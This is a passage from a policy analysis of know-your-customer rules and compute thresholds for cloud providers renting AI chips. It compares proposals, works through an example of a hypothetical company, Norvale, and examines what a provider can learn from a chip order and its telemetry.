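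Two papers extend KYC to other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats Egan and Heim's scheme as a way to enforce a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has the more drastic aim of being able to pause AI development worldwide. Its plan would have providers log all access and use under each customer's verified identity and refuse compute above a threshold to anyone unverified. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would record much less, mainly totals of chip use and their own largest decisions.

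The most detailed recent design, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), differs from earlier ones by having the seller or an outside auditor do the checking. The paper is mainly about companies that sell chips, but it extends some of its methods to cloud providers. If a transaction raised a red flag, such as an order that did not fit the buyer's business, the seller or auditor would look into the buyer's ownership, executives, intended use and locations. The seller would then sign a standard form confirming that it had screened the buyer, verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags. The form would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

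For large cloud customers, an auditor would also compare the declared use with company filings and other public records. The provider would report how much compute each of these customers used twice a year, whereas Heim and Egan asked only for regional totals. Avellar and Grunewald do not define "large". They also want providers to pool information, because a customer can split its work among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to the same weakness in KYC.

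Auditors would give BIS evidence from a source that doesn't stand to lose a sale. They might also ease its staff shortage, although the government would first have to set up a system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC, audits of KYC and reports of compute use as medium in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated opponent could get around them. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, because a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has tested the methods on cloud customers.

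Privacy is the most common objection to all these schemes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an industry-policy think tank's view that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy law. In Lawfare in 2024, Kevin Allison and Paul Triolo expected the US plans to worry allies as well as adversaries, partly because American law would reach customers abroad. However, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the government would learn who the customers were but not what they stored or computed. That is a good answer to concerns about customers' content, but Egan and Heim's list still includes people's home addresses and identity numbers.

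*Closing the Remote Access Loop* also describes a case that a check might catch. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS, and this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A university that gave its real name would be easy to identify, but the provider could refuse it only if a rule required it to.

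| Proposal | Trigger | Data collected | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Highly capable model, judged at first by training compute | Licences held; large uses of compute; users of the model in sensitive cases | A new AI regulator | Not spelled out, but developers and data centres could not operate without a licence |
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Total FLOP at about GPT-4's level, with earlier warnings | Company, staff and owners' identities; purpose; chip use | Commerce Department, for high-risk customers only | Loss of access for the customer; penalties for violations |
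| Heim and Egan, December 2023 | 10^26 operations | Customer and owners' identities; compute contracted by region | Commerce Department | Refusal of listed companies and of customers who fail the check |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | A compute threshold for refusal; logging applies to all use | Verified identity, linked to logs of access and use | National or international overseers | Refusal of unverified customers |
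| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Red flags, or compute use above a level still to be set | Owners, executives, declared use, locations; compute used | BIS, directly or through auditors | Investigation, then existing export penalties |

### A new company asks for 4,000 chips

Suppose Norvale, an invented company, asks to rent 4,000 H100 chips from a large American provider for 90 days. Norvale was formed in Delaware six weeks ago. A holding company in Singapore owns all of it, and five investment funds each own a fifth of the holding company. Norvale says it will train a language model for insurers. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed, the order costs about $43 million.

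The provider has to work out whether the order is large enough to trigger a check. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at most, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. Avellar and Grunewald give the usual formula: multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed achieved and the time in seconds. For Norvale this gives

4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

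If the provider assumes that the chips run at full speed, the answer is 3.1 × 10^25.

Both figures are far below Heim and Egan's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so their scheme would not require an identity check. Norvale would appear only within a regional total, and the provider might count it as American because of its Delaware address. Under Egan and Heim's earlier proposal, the result depends on which figure the provider uses. If the government set the threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, near GPT-4's level, a provider using the full-speed figure would have to do a complete check before the contract began. The realistic figure would reach 62% of the threshold by the last day, enough to trigger the 50% warning but not the check.

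If the check went ahead, the provider would ask Norvale for its company papers, its managers' and owners' details and its plans for the chips. Registries in Delaware and Singapore could confirm that both companies exist, and the provider could screen every name against the US lists. The owners would be harder to identify. No fund holds 25% of the parent, so Norvale may appear to have no beneficial owner by shareholding. But if the same person controls two of the funds, that person controls 40% of Norvale and counts as a beneficial owner. To find out, the provider would have to investigate the funds, which may be in countries with poor records.

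Ownership also matters under the US remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule's application depends partly on whether the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The customer's Singapore address would not show where its parent is based.

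Egan and Heim would also have the provider ask where Norvale, a six-week-old company, got $43 million. If the answer remained unclear, the provider would report Norvale to the Commerce Department and might cut off its access. If Norvale explained the money and showed no other signs of high risk, the provider would record that it had granted the computing power and report nothing.

Under Microsoft's plan, the provider would need to know whether Norvale's model required a licence and, if so, whether Norvale had one. It might also report the order to the regulator as a possible large training run. The insurers' identities would matter only later, if they put the finished model to a sensitive use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have the provider verify Norvale's identity before letting it cross the threshold and log everything it did with the chips.

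Avellar and Grunewald's design would probably give the government the most information about Norvale, even if nothing looked suspicious. If 4,000 chips counted as a large order, Norvale would declare its business, planned workloads and intended operating regions, and acknowledge the prohibited uses. An auditor would compare the declaration with public records and file a form with BIS. The provider would later report about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under Norvale's name. But the auditor could confirm little beyond Norvale's registration because, like any honest start-up, a company this new has no annual reports or past customers.

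None of these schemes would let the provider confirm at the time of the request that Norvale would train a model for insurers. A signed statement and a sensible order for networked chips would fit many other models equally well. The provider also couldn't rule out that Norvale had rented another 4,000 chips from a competing provider, unless the two providers shared information. Nor could it rule out that Norvale would give the finished model to someone the provider would have refused. Norvale might also answer every question truthfully and then change its plans in the fifth week.

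## How large must a request be to trigger a check?

Norvale's order for 4,000 chips would trigger a full check under some proposals and none under others, mainly because the proposals set different thresholds. If a government sets the threshold too low, providers will spend their time investigating ordinary customers, while a threshold that is too high will miss developers the government wanted to find. The government also has to choose what to measure, and some measures are much easier than others to apply on the day a customer asks for chips.

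### What a threshold can measure

The number of chips is the simplest measure because almost every order states it. But a threshold set in chips goes out of date quickly as chips get faster. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the older H100, so a threshold of 1,000 chips would let more than twice as much computing power go unchecked with B200s as with H100s.

Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, corrects for this. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* defines a chip's TPP as its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP stays the same.

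TPP measures how fast chips can work, while training FLOP measures how much work they have done, like speed and distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and so could do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Laws about models generally use the total because a model's abilities depend more on it than on the speed, but when a customer orders chips, the total is only a forecast.

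A provider needs a job's duration to convert computing speed into total operations, but duration means little by itself, since a student might keep one chip for a year. Spending is easy for a provider to see, but it is a poor guide to compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic. Heim and Egan estimated $350 million, assuming $5 an hour. The difference in price explains a factor of 2.8 in this fivefold gap, and the rest implies that Heim and Koessler expected each chip to do more work per hour. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so each year larger training runs would fall below a threshold fixed in dollars.

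### From an order to a number of operations

Norvale's estimate came from a formula: number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time. A request specifies the number of chips and usually their peak speed. A reservation also specifies the time, but a quota does not, because the customer may use it for a day or for years. The share of peak achieved is never known in advance, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and customers sometimes leave them idle. A provider can therefore calculate the most computation a reservation could yield, but has to estimate how much it will actually yield.

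Take a customer exactly at 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the US remote access rule. Dividing by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. If the customer trains on 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the result is

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Over a year, the same chips would do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of 10^25.

At 100% of peak speed, the 760 chips would do 5.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 1.2 × 10^25 on 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is five times the realistic estimate and exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25, while the realistic estimate is less than a quarter of that threshold. A rule written only in terms of "FLOP" leaves the provider to choose which figure to use. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that vague definitions of FLOP create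 loopholes. Heim and Koessler accept that there is no standard method of counting, but they think the details matter little when the largest runs grow about fourfold each year. That is a fair answer for the very largest developers, but not for a customer near the threshold, as Norvale was under Egan and Heim's proposal.

The result is the same for a newer chip. TechPowerUp equates the US threshold with about 330 B200s, which implies roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, or 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, 333 B200s also do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. TPP already accounts for a chip's speed, so a threshold set in TPP needs no revision when Nvidia releases a faster chip.

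The table applies the formula to the main thresholds, again at 40% of 16-bit peak speed.

| Threshold | H100s needed | B200s needed | Installed speed (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 333 | 12 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 800 | 350 | 13 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | 1,430 | 51 |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 8,000 | 3,500 | 127 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | 14,300 | 514 |

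Renting 760 H100s for 90 days at $5 per chip-hour costs about $8 million. Norvale's 4,000 H100s total 63 million TPP, more than five times the US threshold, but its training run would use only about an eighth of 10^26 FLOP.

### What the thresholds do in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Act also allows models to be classified as systemic-risk using other indicators and benchmarks, so a developer that stays below 10^25 may still have to comply.

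President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A company training a model above that level, or planning to, had to tell the US government, describe how it protected the finished model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. It imposed no general duty to make a model safe, and it is no longer in force.

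These duties fall on the developer, who knows how much compute a training run has used. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to the supply of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than this amount of compute to companies that are based, or whose owners are based, in China or another country the rule covers. Needing a licence is a heavier consequence than crossing the threshold in the 2023 order, which mostly required companies to report information.

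The measure also affects which uses count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangements two months before the remote access rule appeared, and found that none of them attached a duty to inference. A threshold in TPP covers both training and inference, since a chip's TPP is the same whatever it is running. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to limit compute that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models.

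A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a very strict limit on training a leading model, because a developer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. It makes more sense as a limit on running or adapting finished models. The US government's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, would have capped many countries' imports of advanced chips at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The new threshold is about a sixty-sixth of that cap, but it applies only to remote access by certain companies.

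### Whether more compute means more danger

Hooker calls compute thresholds, as they stood in 2024, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The essay compares models by their number of parameters, the values that training sets. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on a public leaderboard than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% of BLOOM's parameters. Hooker attributes much of the improvement in small models to better data and training methods.

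These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model may have taken a lot of compute to train if its developer used a lot of text. A large but mediocre model is also only a minor problem for a threshold, since it just triggers an unnecessary check. A small model with dangerous abilities is a bigger problem, and here Hooker's argument is stronger. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and neither the EU nor the US justified the number it chose. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either threshold.

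Developers also have several ways to get more ability from less training compute:

- In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which Fenwick notes could come close to the teacher's ability while staying below 10^25.
- Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
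- A developer can spend more compute at inference, for example by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

Ansari suggests that, with enough compute at inference, a model might need only 10^24 training operations for a skill that would otherwise take 10^26. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold reduction would put the model well below both thresholds.

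Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and a cloud provider can check the estimate. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then test what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. The EU already takes a similar approach to social media and search engines, requiring services with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

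On this view, a crude measure should trigger only a light duty, such as a short identity check or a report to the government, and not an automatic refusal based on size alone. The remote access rule fits this principle only partly, because it requires a licence at a low threshold but only for customers from certain countries. There is a case for considering who the customer is before the size of the request. In 2023, the technology blog Interconnected objected to using compute as the trigger for cloud reporting, because falling costs would keep moving the right threshold and because a regulator would want to know about a blacklisted company running even a tiny workload. Checking every customer against a blacklist avoids having to set a threshold, but it would not catch a dangerous model from an unlisted company.

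Two articles on compute thresholds disagree less than their titles suggest. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models, accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few leading developers talking to the government, but rejects them as a basis for rules that impose real costs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

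### How the thresholds have held up

When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached 10^26 operations, so the US threshold applied to nothing on the market. By April 2025 there were two such models and about 30 above 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold each year, that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release, and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

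The forecasts depend heavily on those assumptions, and the database behind them leaves out many lesser-known models. But a fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading companies will almost certainly come to cover dozens of models, and a regulator that wants to examine each one closely will need more staff or a higher threshold.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year and combined with other measures of performance. A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable, but if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is dangerous this year, it will still be dangerous when the threshold has risen above it. Better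 algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, and Heim and Koessler see arguments for moving it in either direction. A cloud provider also couldn't work out a moving threshold by itself, because it doesn't know the size of its competitors' largest runs, so the regulator would have to publish a new number regularly.

Changes in how developers use compute have been a bigger problem for the thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They recommended this even though improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks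 and training strengthens whatever led to success, so leaving it out would now miss a substantial part of the total. The EU's approach handles this change better because the Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines ability among the most advanced models, because of compute used at inference, software that lets models act as agents, and compression that lets models run on ordinary computers. Ansari still keeps training thresholds as a "pre-screen", which is close to Heim and Koessler's position two years earlier. The evidence so far supports using a threshold to find the leading developers, but gives much less support to treating everyone below it as safe.

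A cloud provider that counts chip-hours avoids some of these problems because it counts pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it also counts inference. A company that ran a finished chatbot on 4,000 H100s for a year, at the same 40% of peak speed, would reach 5 × 10^25 operations without training anything. To distinguish training from inference, the provider needs information about what the machines are doing.

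### Adding up accounts, months and sites

A threshold works only if it applies to the customer's total computing power across all accounts. Large companies have ordinary reasons to open separate accounts for departments and projects. Ten accounts with 325 H100s each would together reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, although each alone would reach only a tenth of that. The provider should therefore add together all the accounts under the same ultimate owner. This requires knowing who owns the accounts before it can tell whether the customer is large enough to be asked about ownership, so some identity checks must start well below the threshold.

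A developer can also spread a training run over several reservations by saving a half-trained model and continuing later. Four successive 90-day reservations of 8,200 H100s would together reach 10^26 operations, though each would account for only a quarter of the total. But if the provider never resets the count, any customer who stays long enough will cross the threshold. A university that kept 100 H100s busy would reach 10^25 in about eight years. A rule based on total FLOP therefore needs a counting period long enough to cover a slow training run but short enough to leave out small, long-term customers.

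TPP doesn't accumulate over time, which makes it simpler to apply but can give odd results. A customer with 700 H100s has 11.1 million TPP and can run them all year without reaching the US threshold, doing about 8.7 × 10^24 operations. A customer who uses 800 H100s for a single day is above the threshold, at 12.6 million TPP, but does less than 1/300 as many operations.

Large cloud customers also use more than one site. If a rule counted each building separately, a company with 400 H100s in each of two data centres would stay below the threshold, with 6.3 million TPP at each. The remote access rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute they provide to the companies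 the rule covers.

Accounts of the rule differ on which chips count towards the total. TechPowerUp counts every AI chip in the facility, while a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), counts only the computing power provided to a covered company. If a data centre with 20,000 H100s rents 50 of them to a Chinese company, the total is 316 million TPP on TechPowerUp's reading and 790,000 on Wiley's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers to giving such a company access to "a significant volume of computing power", which favours Wiley's reading. Data centres also have a direct stake in whether ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each should count as one total of 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on how the rule adds up compute.

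The same problem arises when a customer rents from competing providers. If Norvale split its order equally between two companies, each would calculate about 6 × 10^24 operations, but the total would be above 10^25. A government agency that received both figures could add them if both companies had identified Norvale in the same way.

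## What can a provider tell about a workload when it grants the request?

A provider can use an order for chips to calculate the most computing the customer could do. Working out what the customer will do with the chips is harder because the workload hasn't run yet. The provider has the customer's account details, the order, whatever the customer says about its plans and, for an existing customer, records of earlier use.

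### What the provider has on the day of the order

| Information | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Which account is responsible; a search of sanctions lists | Who ultimately owns the customer; who will use the chips |
| Chip model and number | The machines' top speed; whether a large job is possible | How many jobs will share the chips, and of what kind |
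| Network between machines | Whether the chips can work together on one job | Whether that job is training, inference or science |
| Region | Which country the data centre is in | Where the customer's staff and users are |
| Duration | Together with the chips, the most operations possible | Whether the customer will use the whole period |
| Stated purpose | A statement to compare with later conduct | Whether it is true |
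| Past use | What this customer usually does | What a new customer, or an old one with a new project, will do |

According to Heim and colleagues, customers can falsify many of their personal details, but the type of machine they ordered and the hours they used it are very difficult or impossible to fake. The provider supplies the machines and records the hours, so it does not have to trust the customer about either. To check customers' names and owners, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include paying for an intelligence report on the customer. Providers could afford this for the few customers who order enough chips to train a leading model, but not for everyone with an account.

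### What the chips and network suggest

The hardware a customer requests is the best clue to what they plan to do with it. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, so the customer needs a fast network between the machines. Heim and colleagues argue that a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on such a network in 2024 was much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training.

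A request for tightly networked chips makes training more likely but not certain, because other work also runs on them. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) draws on recordings of network traffic from a large Microsoft Azure cluster and from Alps, a Swiss scientific supercomputer. The recordings cover training, including one job on 4,096 GPUs, and inference with DeepSeek and Llama models. Inference produced smaller messages in shorter bursts. A provider might notice that difference once a job was running, but a customer planning to train a model and one planning to run inference could place identical orders.

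A provider can draw a firmer conclusion about a small order. Eight H100s running for a week at 40% of their top speed do about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the customer cannot train a model of that size with this order alone. The provider can therefore rule out large training runs for most customers without knowing anything about their plans.

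The duration is also more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers 7,399 jobs on a GPU cluster, whose running times bunched around particular values. This suggests that many users accepted a preset time limit instead of estimating how long they needed. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s used only by one medical language-model project, where jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the GPU time. Developers often don't know how long training should last, so they set a generous maximum, watch the results and stop when the model no longer improves. These figures are for jobs within a cluster. A customer paying up front for a cloud reservation has more reason to choose the length carefully, but it may still not know how much of the period each job will take.

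### Predicting from past use

The best evidence on what a provider can predict when a customer requests computing power comes from *Resource Central*, a 2017 Microsoft paper by Cortez, Bonde and colleagues. They examined three months of virtual machines on Azure. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that a customer can use like a separate one. A customer's new machines tended to behave much like its earlier ones, so the researchers used this history to predict how long a machine would last, how heavily it would use its processors, what type of workload it would run and how many machines the customer would deploy together.

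The predictions were broad categories, such as a lifetime of up to 15 minutes, up to an hour, up to a day, or longer. They were right 79% of the time for lifetime and 90% for type of use, with deployment size in between. Type of use had only two categories, interactive work, where a person may be waiting for a response, and work that can tolerate delay. Cortez and colleagues assigned these labels by looking for a daily rise and fall in processor use. A similar method might distinguish a busy chatbot from a training run, but it would not show what either model could do.

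Microsoft wanted the predictions so that it could fit more virtual machines onto its servers. For that purpose, 90% accuracy is very useful and a mistake does little harm. The same accuracy is less useful for oversight, because the cases of interest are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are for training runs that a regulator wants to know about, and its predictions are right 90% of the time for both kinds of request. It would correctly flag nine of the training runs and wrongly flag 999 other requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Considering only very large orders would remove most of the false alarms, but the provider would then be identifying training runs mainly by the size of the order, not by the predictions.

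Ordinary virtual machines are also a poor guide to AI clusters. Azure had a huge number of them, and customers repeatedly started similar ones, whereas a company may order chips for a leading model only once or twice a year. Older studies of AI clusters may be misleading too. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023 with earlier ones that ran a wider mix of AI work. Single-GPU jobs took more than 68% of GPU time at Alibaba in 2020, but less than 2% in the Shanghai clusters.

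Researchers have since built predictors for GPU clusters. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, used 3.36 million jobs from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company with 6,416 GPUs in the clusters concerned. Their system estimates a job's GPU time, the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time, when an employee submits it:

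expected GPU time = *N* × [*λH* + (1 − *λ*)*M*].

Here *N* is the number of GPUs, *H* is an estimate of the running time based on similar past jobs, *M* is a machine-learning model's estimate of the running time, and *λ* sets the relative weight of *H* and *M*. To calculate *H*, the system first looks for jobs by the same user with similar names. If there are none, it uses the average running time of that user's jobs with the same number of GPUs. For a new user, it uses the average for everyone's jobs of that size. In simulations, running the jobs with the lowest expected GPU time first cut the average completion time by a factor of up to 6.5.

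SenseTime could read the names its own employees gave their jobs. A cloud provider that rents out a whole cluster usually cannot, because the customer runs its own scheduler. The method is also of little use for new customers. *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (2025) has this weakness to a greater degree. It relies on the finding that users submitted nearly 65% of jobs at least five times in two months. Its scheduler predicts zero training steps for any job with no earlier submissions, so that the job starts quickly. This is reasonable for managing a queue, but a regulator would be most interested in those new jobs.

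The largest and most recent of these studies, *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026), uses 40 million records from Alibaba to try to predict whether a job that has been given GPUs will ever become ready to run. More than half of the jobs (52.7%) never did. Given one job that became ready and one that did not, the model ranked the two correctly about 82% of the time. The number of GPUs requested contributed least to the prediction, behind the type of job, the duration and the chip model.

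That result probably overstates what a provider could predict from a request alone. Two of the nine inputs were how long the job waited for a place and how many other requests shared its machine, which a provider doesn't know when the request arrives. Zhang and Liao call the duration "declared", but it comes from a table summarising job executions and may partly reflect how long the jobs ran. More importantly for oversight, the inputs included the type of job, the type of model and whether the request was for generative AI. A regulator would want to find out much of this information, but Zhang and Liao used it to make their predictions rather than trying to predict it.

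### What the order cannot contain

Cloud companies design their services to protect customers' secrets, so a provider normally has no access to a customer's code, training data or settings. It therefore can't tell from the request which model the customer will train, or whether the customer will start with a new model or an existing one.

The Japanese cluster illustrates how much this leaves open. Its operator chose 800 chips so that a developer could continue training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, within four months, with room for repeated and overlapping runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so one run would need about

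6 × (70 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

At 40% of top speed, the 800 chips could do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in four months. That is enough for 26 such runs, or one run 26 times as large. Heim and colleagues call the total a "compute budget", which the customer can divide among jobs as it likes. An order for 800 chips for four months would look the same to the provider however the customer planned to divide the budget.

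The budget also leaves out training that someone else has already done. The medical project started with two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Meta had trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as the 300 billion in the cluster's design. A provider that judged the final model by the chips the project used would miss nearly all the compute that went into it.

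A long reservation can cover thousands of jobs. Kalos, one of the two Shanghai clusters, had 2,416 GPUs and ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months. If the laboratory had rented Kalos from a cloud provider, one grant could have covered all of them. Pretraining accounted for 3.2% of the jobs and 94% of the GPU time, while evaluation, which means testing models, accounted for 92.9% of the jobs but only 0.8% of the GPU time. It helps a regulator that a few hundred jobs used almost all the compute, but nobody could have identified those jobs from the order for the cluster.

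An operator may have no reliable labels for jobs even after they have run. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) studied an academic cluster that ran training, batch inference and live services. It had to sort the jobs by searching for keywords in the job records, and it put the rest in a group called "others".

Customers also change what they use their computing power for, often for ordinary reasons. From mid-January to early March 2025, the medical project regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 machines to continue training its models. From mid-February, it ran more jobs on 3 to 16 machines, which Konishi and colleagues attribute to a move towards fine-tuning for specific tasks. The team had the same machines throughout and did not need a new grant. The change can be much greater over several years. For example, xAI's Colossus 1 went from training xAI's own models to serving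 Anthropic.

### What a declaration of purpose is worth

A provider can ask the customer what the chips are for, but it usually can't check the answer when it grants the request. The answer becomes useful later, when the provider can compare it with the machines' activity, as Heim and colleagues propose. Without a declaration, signs of a large training run might not indicate a problem, because training a model is legal and common.

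A declaration also makes lying risky. The contract can allow the provider to end the service if it discovers a false statement, and a false statement to a government can be an offence in itself. The authorities would then have to prove only that the customer lied about its plans, which may be much easier than proving that its model was dangerous. The US government already relies on promises it cannot verify in advance. Under a Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, licences to export certain AI chips to China depend on several assurances, including that the recipient will screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

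The threat of punishment works best on companies with something to lose. A large developer would risk its reputation and its supply of chips by lying. Norvale, the hypothetical six-week-old company, could close, and its real owners might be in a country that would not help an American investigation. The customers a government worries about most may therefore be the least afraid of making a false declaration.

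On a request form, "AI research" would be a true answer for almost any customer, so it is nearly useless. It would be better for providers to ask whether the customer will train a model or run one, how large its biggest training run will be, which existing model it will start with, and whether anyone else will use the chips. Investigators could check these answers later. The form should also have no default answer, because users seem to accept preset time limits readily.

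More precise answers go out of date sooner, and a customer that changes its plans has not lied. If the law punished every difference between declared and actual work, customers would protect themselves by listing every possible use. Requiring customers to update their declarations before major changes, such as starting a training run above a stated size, would avoid much of this problem. The medical project could have declared further training followed by fine-tuning, and would have had nothing to update when it moved from one to the other.

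Labels can be informative even when nobody checks them. In Zhang and Liao's model, a group of four labels, including the type of job and the type of model, influenced the predictions more than any other group of inputs. But the company used those labels to run its own clusters, where users probably had little to gain from a false one. If a cloud provider quickly approved requests with one label and spent weeks questioning requests with another, some customers would learn to use the first label even when it was false.

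### Which rules a provider can apply at the grant

The provider can determine how much compute it is granting and where the chips are, because it owns or controls the machines. It can also identify the customer, though with less certainty when the customer's owners are hidden or the customer is a reseller. If a rule relies only on these facts, the provider can apply it before the chips start running. Examples include a ban on supplying a listed company, a limit on the speed of the chips a customer may rent and a requirement to use data centres in certain countries.

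A rule that depends on a workload's purpose is much harder to apply when the provider grants the request. President Biden's 2023 executive order had a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A provider could not have told from a request for chips whether a customer would use such data. Egan and Heim's scheme has a similar difficulty. It covers model development but not large-scale inference, and a provider can't reliably tell at the time of the request which large customers the scheme excludes.

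One solution is to base the rule on what the customer could do with the chips. The total compute in a reservation is an upper limit on any single job, so a government could presume that every order large enough for a regulated training run is for one, unless the customer shows otherwise. This would catch a developer that lied about its purpose, as long as it placed the order under one identity. It would also mean questioning companies that only want to run a chatbot, and they might struggle to prove that they would never train anything.

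It is even harder for a provider to judge how dangerous a model will be, because the model does not exist yet. Even an honest developer could not say for certain what it will be able to do, and by the time anyone can test it, the developer has already used the chips.

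## What does measuring the running workload add?

Once a customer's machines start, the provider can supplement the order and the customer's declaration with measurements, usually called telemetry. These show how busy the chips are, how much memory they use, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. The provider can collect telemetry without reading the customer's code or data.

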